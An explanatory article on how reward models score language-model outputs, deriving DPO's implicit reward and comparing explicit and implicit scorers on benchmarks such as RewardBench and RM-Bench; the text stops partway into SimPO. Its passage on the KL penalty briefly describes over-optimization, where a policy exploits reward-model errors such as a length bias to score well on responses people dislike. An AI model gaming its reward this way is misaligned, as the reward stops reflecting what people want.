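# Implicit and explicit reward models: how well a language model's own probabilities score its outputs

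## What reward models do and how they are tested

A reward model is a language model adapted to take a prompt and a response and return one number for how good the response is. Most reward models produce this number with an extra output layer added to the language model. Developers use the numbers in post-training, the stage that turns a network trained to continue internet text into an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the probabilities a language model assigns to its own answers can serve as the same kind of score, without the extra layer. Later experiments have mostly found that models with the extra layer rank answers more accurately, but the size of the advantage varies widely and it does not appear on every kind of test.

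### Why post-training needs a score

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model by Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to write about gambling law and to state that 2009 began on a Thursday.

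Fine-tuning on human-written answers fixes the format of a model's answers but does less to improve their quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Imitation training does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, since both depart from the human text. It also teaches the model to imitate the bad examples in the data along with the good ones. Rafailov and colleagues add the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers.

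Imitation provides no signal that one answer is better than another. People can provide that signal with fairly little effort, because comparing two answers is often easier than writing an expert one. In one post from the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues, a young man asks Reddit for advice about a date at the beach. One summary mentions the date, the girl and the beach. Another adds that this is his first date ever, that they will cycle there and that he is nervous. A labeler who picks the fuller summary creates a preference pair, which consists of the prompt $x$ (the post), the chosen response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$.

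Labelers can also rank more than two responses at once. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Because the labels are noisy, a reward model trained on them learns something like the labelers' average preference.

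### From pairs to numbers

To get from "this one is better" to a number, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, turns this into

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

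The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal reward, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. This rises to 73% for the response with the higher reward if the rewards differ by 1, and to 95% if they differ by 3.

Only this difference, the reward margin, enters the formula. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. A reward of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and the pairs give no basis for comparing answers to different prompts. Developers often fix the zero point by hand, for instance by shifting the scores until the human reference answers average 0. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and the derivation of the implicit reward depends on this equivalence.

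The Bradley-Terry model is a fairly strong assumption about people. It gives each response a single number, so it cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The textbook calls it a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

Training then looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. For one preference pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

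and the training procedure minimizes its average over the dataset. Some values show how it behaves. With a margin of zero the loss is 0.69. With the chosen response ahead by 2 it falls to 0.13, and with the chosen response behind by 2 it rises to 2.13. The slope changes too: the push on the margin is about seven times as strong in the misordered case as in the well-ordered one. Most of the effort goes to pairs that the model still gets wrong, although the loss never quite reaches zero and even a correctly ordered pair keeps pulling its two scores a little further apart.

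Overfitting is a common concern when training reward models. The InstructGPT team found that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch prevented this. Going through the data only once is still the usual default, although Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that another pass can help.

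### The reward head, and two ways to do without it

Nothing so far says how a language model comes to output $r$. In ordinary use, the network converts a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a long vector at each position, called the hidden representation. A final layer, the unembedding matrix, then converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. To build an explicit reward model, developers remove this final layer and put a reward head in its place. The head is a single vector $u$ of weights, and the reward is its inner product with the hidden representation of the whole text:

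$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle.$$

Here $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation at the last token, usually a special marker for the end of the response. The choice of position matters because these networks process text from left to right, so only the last position can draw on the complete response. In the standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, the outputs at all earlier positions go unused. (Some implementations also add a constant to the score, which cancels in every comparison.)

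The design of reward models has changed little since *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where the reward model was a copy of the language model with a randomly initialized linear layer on top. Training adjusts the whole network along with that layer, so the hidden representation shifts toward features that separate chosen from rejected responses. Scoring a response takes one pass through the network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of models that answer in a single pass, lists sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. According to the survey, larger reward models generally transfer better to new material. However, the InstructGPT team used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly to save compute and partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

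A policy, meaning a language model treated as a distribution over responses to a prompt, can also serve as an implicit reward model. It then scores a response by how much more probable the response is under the policy than under a reference model, normally the model from which the policy's training started. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit and explicit reward models can be trained on the same preference pairs, with the same loss and from the same starting model, so that they differ only in how the score is computed from the network.

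Another option is a generative judge, a language model that receives the prompt, the response and a question about whether the response is good. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on solutions already labeled correct or incorrect, then asked it "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. In a variant, the judge first writes out its reasoning, and the score is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 attempts. When a judge of this second kind, built on the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma2-9B, chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers to grade-school math problems, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Developers can also prompt an off-the-shelf model without fine-tuning it, an approach commonly called LLM-as-a-judge, but this did worse than the trained judges in the same experiments.

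### Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N accuracy

The basic test of a reward model uses preference pairs that were not in its training data. The model scores the two responses separately, and the pair counts as a success if the chosen response gets the higher score. Pairwise accuracy is the share of successes, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{acc} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y^+,y^-) \in S} \Big( \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+) = r(x,y^-)\big] \Big).$$

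Here $S$ is the set of test pairs, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Random scores give 50%.

The highest accuracy a reward model can reach on a test set depends on where the labels came from. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark RewardBench, reports that older test sets have a ceiling somewhere between 60 and 70% because the annotators disagreed with one another. An accuracy of 68% could be close to the best possible on such a set, but it would be poor on pairs where the rejected response contains a known bug or a false statement. Accuracy figures from different test sets are therefore not directly comparable, which matters when two studies report gaps of different sizes.

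Pairwise accuracy also ignores the reward margin, so a chosen response that scores 0.01 above the rejected one counts as much as one that scores 5 above it. This is partly an advantage when comparing explicit and implicit reward models, because their scores have no common unit and pairwise accuracy depends only on how each model orders the two responses.

Best-of-N accuracy extends the test to more candidates. The model scores N responses to a prompt, one of which is correct, and succeeds if the correct response gets the highest score. Malik and colleagues use four candidates in most of their benchmark, so chance is 25%. If a scorer preferred the correct response to each of the other three 80% of the time, and the three comparisons were independent, it would rank the correct response first only 51% of the time. In practice they are not independent, because one high score for the correct response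 wins all three at once, which is also why chance is 25% and not 12.5%. Even so, the same scorer will have much lower accuracy on four-way tests than on pairs.

On this benchmark, the top explicit reward model averaged 84.1 and the best generative judge 82.1. This small gap is consistent with the textbook's claim that generative judges tend to trail other reward models on such evaluations.

Best-of-N is also the name of a procedure that people use in practice. They sample N responses from a policy, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. The accuracy test imitates this procedure, but with the right answer known in advance.

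### What happens to the score afterwards

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. In the summarization experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, readers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

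Training does not maximize the reward alone. It also charges a price for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. That difference is the log-ratio, from which an implicit reward model computes its score. The coefficient beta ($\beta$) multiplies the log-ratio to give the penalty subtracted from the reward. For example, if training has made a response twenty times as probable as it was at the start, the log-ratio is about 3, and with a beta of 0.1 the penalty is 0.3.

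The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and does so reliably only for text that resembles its training data. A policy that moves far enough from such text will produce responses that score well but that no reader would like, which is called over-optimization. The penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model scores reliably, and also makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

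Training this way takes a lot of computing resources. With PPO, the classic reinforcement learning algorithm for it, a developer has to run the policy, the reference model, the reward model and another network that estimates future reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The resulting policy is also an implicit reward model and needs no further training to serve as one. If it also scored outputs accurately, the developer could use it to filter training data, choose among sampled answers or label new preference pairs without training a second model.

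If a scorer with 70% pairwise accuracy labels new pairs similar to those in its test, about 30% of the labels will be wrong, and the next round of training will treat them as correct. Random errors may partly cancel out over a large dataset, but systematic errors, such as favoring longer responses, will not, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes DPO as simplifying optimization but weakening generalization.

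## How a policy's probabilities become a reward

For any fixed reward function, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty has an exact formula, which researchers knew before DPO. To derive DPO, Rafailov and colleagues solved that formula for the reward. The reward of a response then depends only on its probability under the policy, its probability under the reference model, and a term that all responses to the same prompt share.

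### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt $x$ and a fixed reward function $r$. Because the KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, the RLHF objective fits into a single average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization. Writing $r/\beta$ as $\log \exp(r/\beta)$ then moves the reward under the logarithm:

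$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)} \right].$$

This is almost a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator, summed over all responses, need not equal 1, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum solves the problem:

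$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the minimum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

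In other words, the optimal policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and beta is 0.1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
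| C | 0.20 | 0.2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The products add up to $Z = 2.79$. A reward advantage of just 0.2 over A moves C from the least probable response to the most probable. With a beta of 1, the same rewards would barely change the probabilities, and the optimal ones would be 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23.

The sum $Z(x)$ is the partition function, and it has too many terms to add up for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible responses of exactly 20 tokens. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as the reason for rearranging the formula instead of using it directly. Estimating $Z(x)$ by sampling can also be unreliable, because $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses from the reference model, and a few rare high-reward responses can dominate that average when $\beta$ is small.

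*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) gets around the problem by replacing each response's reward with its quantile among the rewards of the reference model's own responses. These quantiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so $Z(x)$ has the same known value, $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$, for every prompt. DPO keeps the original reward and doesn't need $Z(x)$.

### Solving for the reward

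Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is beta times the log-ratio. The second is unknown, but it is the same number for every response to $x$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, and in that difference the unknown term cancels:

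$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues then replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Putting the difference into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

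$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right).$$

This loss is the same as an explicit reward model's, except that the implicit reward $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ replaces the reward head's output. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one from each model for each response. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The reference model stays frozen. The policy normally starts as a copy of it, so every implicit reward is zero when training begins.

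The gradient of the loss raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the current reward margin. As with an explicit reward model, this weight is largest for misordered pairs. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the language model could degenerate.

Beta sets how much a response's probability has to change for a given reward. At 0.1, their default, a response has to become about 22,000 times as probable to gain a reward of 1. At 0.5, which they used for summarization, a factor of 7.4 is enough. After training, doubling beta doubles all the implicit rewards and leaves their order unchanged. Similarly, *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward and the KL coefficient by the same positive number does not change which policy is optimal.

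As long as the policy and the reference model both give every response a positive probability, the scaled log-ratio is a reward function for which the policy is exactly optimal. This is true even if the policy is only halfway through training or was trained on mislabeled pairs, and the implicit reward changes with every update to the policy. The algebra therefore doesn't guarantee that the implicit reward agrees with anyone's preferences.

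### An example with two responses

Suppose that beta is 0.1 and that the two models assign the following log-probabilities to a preference pair:

| Response | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −45 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Rejected | −38 | −36 | −2 | −0.2 |

The reward margin is 0.5, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.62. A test of pairwise accuracy counts this pair as correct. Yet the policy is still $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely to generate the rejected response as the chosen one. Under the reference model the factor was $e^9$, or about 8,100. Training has moved the policy a long way toward the chosen response without reversing the order, and the implicit reward measures only that change.

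Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the relation behind this as

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)}{\beta}.$$

With the numbers above, this is $-4 = -9 + 5$. The margin would have to exceed 0.9 before the policy favored the chosen response. They conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy assigns every chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. That seems too strong, because the relation holds whatever the sign of the left-hand side. RLHF with the same reward, beta and reference model would also favor the rejected response, as they acknowledge. Their examples better support the view that the objective itself can be a poor choice when the reference model assigns the rejected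 response a much higher probability than the chosen one.

They also argue that DPO can get stuck before the order reverses, because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. How serious this is depends on the starting gap. In the example, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ would fall from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.29 when the two responses become equally probable, which still leaves a substantial gradient. If the reference model gave the rejected response a log-probability 50 higher than the chosen one, instead of 9 higher, the factor would fall to 0.007 by that point.

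### The normalization constraint

Preference pairs determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. An implicit reward has no such freedom, because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1. Since $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ is just the ratio of the two probabilities,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\exp\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)\big] = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 1.$$

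For every prompt, then, the average of $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ over samples from the reference model is 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of equivalent reward functions has exactly one member that meets this condition. The log-ratio form can therefore represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences. In the example with responses A, B and C, the rewards 0, 0.1 and 0.2 become −0.103, −0.003 and 0.097. Each reward drops by $\beta \log Z = 0.103$, so the differences between them stay the same.

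The size of the shift varies from prompt to prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which someone decides whether to keep or replace an engine at low or high mileage. The mileage corresponds to the prompt and the decision to the response. With a beta of 0.5, the rewards recovered from the optimal policy are 0.76 lower than the original rewards for both decisions at low mileage, and 0.10 higher for both at high mileage. The recovered rewards still rank keeping and replacing correctly at each mileage, but comparing rewards between the two mileages would be misleading.

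Because of the constraint, raising the implicit reward of some responses lowers that of others. A response's probability also cannot exceed 1, so its implicit reward cannot exceed $-\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. If the reference model answers a question with "Yes" 90% of the time, the implicit reward of "Yes" can be at most about 0.01 at a beta of 0.1. The chosen response in the two-response example has a reference log-probability of −45, so its implicit reward could in principle reach 4.5. Implicit reward has no lower limit, so training can still produce a margin of any size by lowering the probability of the rejected response.

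The implicit reward, averaged over samples from the reference model, can never be positive. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that this average equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. When they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Reddit summaries with DPO, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell, even though the margin between them grew. Their explanation is that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before applying DPO. If that fine-tuning works well, the chosen responses look like typical samples from the reference model, so their average reward has to fall. Without this fine-tuning, the rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

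When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses gain it, and the DPO loss does not control which ones. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three responses that have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 under the reference model. The only training pair prefers the second response to the first. Suppose the policy ends up at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The second response is now twice as probable as the first, which fits the label, but most of the probability has gone to a response that no labeler rated. Probabilities of about 0.23, 0.47 and 0.30 would give the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in the pair.

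They add a penalty on changes in the pair's total probability, computed from length-normalized probabilities so that long responses do not distort it. They report that reward modeling with the penalty is comparable or better across datasets. The penalty favors keeping the total probability of unrated responses roughly where it was, which the DPO loss does not do. It does not enforce the normalization constraint, which a language model already satisfies because its output layer produces probabilities that sum to 1.

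An explicit reward head outputs an inner product rather than a probability, so its scores have no normalization constraint, and training can raise the scores of all responses to a prompt together. The responses still share one network, so an update on one can change the scores of the rest, but nothing fixes their average. The usual correction is to set the zero point manually, using human-written answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this correction as a rough, single-sample estimate of the $\beta \log Z(x)$ term, which an implicit reward already includes.

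### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

The algebra requires only that the reference model gives every response a positive probability, that beta is positive, and that $Z(x)$ is finite. A softmax output layer ensures the first condition. Many more conditions must hold for training on the DPO loss to recover the policy that RLHF would reach with the true reward.

DPO assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward function. If they don't, DPO fits the nearest Bradley-Terry approximation. An explicit reward model trained with the same loss makes the same assumption, so the assumption does little to distinguish the two kinds of model.

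The policy class, which is the set of distributions the network can represent under some setting of its weights, must also contain the optimal policy. RLHF uses one network to express the reward and another to express the policy, whereas DPO uses a single network for both. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies under exact optimization if both the reward class and the policy class are expressive enough. If the policy class is too narrow, the results can differ, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case where DPO lowers the expected reward even with unlimited Bradley-Terry data.

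Finally, there must be enough pairs, and they must cover the responses whose rewards matter. If labelers would prefer one response to another 62% of the time, the true margin is 0.5, but estimating it takes many labels on that pair or on similar ones. Even a million labels on the first two responses in Im and colleagues' example would leave the reward of the third undetermined, because no comparison connects it to the others.

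### Why a shared optimum does not settle the comparison

If all these conditions held and training reached the optimum, explicit and implicit reward models would assign the same margin to every pair of responses, so their pairwise accuracy would be identical. Any accuracy gap in experiments must therefore arise because some condition fails, training doesn't reach the optimum, or both.

One shortfall comes from having only a single label for each pair. A model flexible enough to order all the training pairs correctly reaches the lowest loss only when the margins between its scores are infinite, not when they match the true margins. Developers stop training long before then, so the final scores depend on the path training took.

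A training step on an explicit reward model adjusts the reward head and the hidden representation of the complete text, while a step on an implicit one changes the probabilities of the specific tokens in the two responses. Razin and colleagues note that raising the implicit reward of a response always raises its probability, but raising an explicit reward does not. Both models may fit the training pairs equally well, but how they score a new response depends on how these changes carry over to text outside the training data. When the data are finite, the equality at the optimum does not restrict how the changes carry over.

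The original DPO experiments give evidence that methods with the same objective can produce different policies. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, they compared the reward each policy achieved with its KL divergence from the reference model. Exact solutions to the objective under the true reward would all lie on a single curve of reward against KL divergence. But DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores.

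That result favors DPO, but it is about the text the policies wrote, not how accurately they score other text. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tested the scoring directly. Its DPO policies fit the training pairs about as well as explicit reward models did, but were less accurate on pairs from other distributions.

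## Scoring with other formulas: no reference model, length averaging and untuned models

The log-ratio requires the exact reference model from which the policy's training started, and developers who release a policy don't always name it. Lambert and colleagues give the examples of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models, whose documentation contains little more than the fact that they were trained with DPO. Guessing the reference model is risky, because accuracy fell to about the level of random scoring when Lambert and colleagues used a similar but different base model. The reference model also takes extra memory unless the evaluator runs the two models one after the other.

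The obvious alternative is to score with the policy's log-probability alone. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), a training method from 2024, also drops the reference model but divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, written $|y|$. The table applies both formulas to the preference pair from the previous section, with 30 tokens in the chosen response and 20 in the rejected one:

| Score | Formula | Chosen | Rejected | Higher score |
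|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ | 3 | −2 | Chosen |
| Raw log-probability | $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | −42 | −38 | Rejected |
| Average per token | $\frac{1}{\lvert y\rvert} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | −1.4 | −1.9 | Chosen |

The result in the middle row is due to length. The chosen response's tokens are more probable on average, but its ten extra tokens lower its total by about 14, which is more than the gap of 4 between the two responses.

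### Leaving out the reference model

If the reference model gave every response the same probability, the log-ratio would reduce to the raw log-probability. Real reference models assign higher probability to short answers, stock phrases and common topics, whether or not anyone prefers them, and the policy inherits most of these tendencies. Subtracting the reference log-probability removes them from the score.

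Lambert and colleagues scored DPO models on RewardBench with and without their reference models. Their table lists fourteen models, although its caption mentions ten. The rows below show five of them and the mean of all fourteen. The last four columns give the percentage-point change in each category when the reference model is left out.

| Model | With reference | Without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
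|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| Mean of all fourteen | 74.5 | 62.9 | −0.3 | −20.8 | −28.3 | +3.2 |

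All fourteen models lost accuracy overall, by between 4.5 and 18.0 points. These drops are more reliable than the accuracies themselves, because the averages don't match those in the benchmark's main ranking. Mixtral, for example, scores 74.7 there. The main ranking also includes older test sets, but they explain only part of the difference.

Removing the reference model hardly lowers the reasoning score. Many of the reasoning pairs consist of a correct program and a copy with a bug, which differ by one or two tokens. The two programs have nearly the same length and style, so the reference model has little to correct, and the bug itself is often improbable text. The loss on safety is large. In many of the safety pairs the chosen response is a refusal, and training plausibly made refusals much more probable than before without making them more probable than compliant answers. Unlike the raw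 log-probability, the log-ratio measures that increase.

The three Qwen models scored 25 to 36 points higher on ordinary chat without the reference model. With it, they scored only 54 to 62% on chat in the main ranking, where most of the other leading DPO models were above 90%. Qwen's developers did not document the reference model, so a mismatch may explain the low scores. But the same models did well on Chat Hard and Reasoning with the reference, so it can't have been entirely wrong.

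*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on policies trained with DPO on four preference datasets. Accuracy was 57.5 to 62.1% with the reference model and 44.6 to 54.4% without it, a loss of 6 to 14 points depending on the dataset. Explicit reward models trained on the same datasets were always less accurate than the implicit models scored with the reference model and more accurate than those scored without it.

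RM-Bench is especially hard for raw log-probability scoring. Each prompt comes with a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, four of which are between a concise answer and a detailed one. In the chat category, concise answers average about 40 tokens and detailed ones at least 350, so the concise answer will nearly always have the higher summed log-probability. It is correct in only two of the four comparisons, so a scorer that always prefers the shorter answer gets half of them right.

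### How seldom tuned policies favor the chosen response

Raw log-probability fails even on data that closely resemble what a policy was trained on. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They measured it for four public models tuned with DPO or RLHF, on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of preference data:

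| Model | Raw | Average per token | Raw, if training were perfect (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

The results in the first column are worse than chance. Chen and colleagues point out that chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers their probability. Averaging over tokens corrects for this, but the result is still barely above chance.

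The last column is calculated from the relation in the previous section between the policy's preference, the reference model's preference and the reward margin. The margin is computed from the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. In the running example it has to exceed 0.9, so the order would reverse if more than 71% of raters preferred the chosen response. Chen and colleagues computed the share of pairs that would be ordered correctly for a range of betas, and the table gives the median. They treat a unanimous vote as near-certainty, which probably makes these ceilings too high, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

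Like Yang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to pairs where the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the preferred one, but they express the difficulty as the loss that training must reach to correct the order. If the rejected response's reference log-probability is higher by $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair is at or below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$, which is 0.34 in the running example. Longer responses tend to have larger differences in log-probability, and the pairs that Chen and colleagues identify as hard to learn are substantially longer than the easy ones.

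They also observed this while training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where they followed 1,000 of the training pairs. When the Pythia model's validation loss reached its minimum, fewer than 10% of the pairs that had started in the wrong order had switched to the right order. The reward margins had grown steadily until then, mostly on pairs that the reference model already ordered correctly.

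The paper's title is not a verdict on implicit reward models, though it sounds like one. The pair in the first table counts as a failure under ranking accuracy but a success under the log-ratio. Chen and colleagues also distinguish the two measures, but they consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because people sample text from the policy, not the ratio. That is a fair point about generating text, but for scoring text, their results mainly support keeping the reference model.

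Even for generation, ranking accuracy does not reliably show how well a model performs. Early in DPO training, it rose with the win rate, which is how often an automated judge based on GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### SimPO's average

SimPO builds the average into training. Its score and its loss for one pair are

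$$s(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-) - m_0\big).$$

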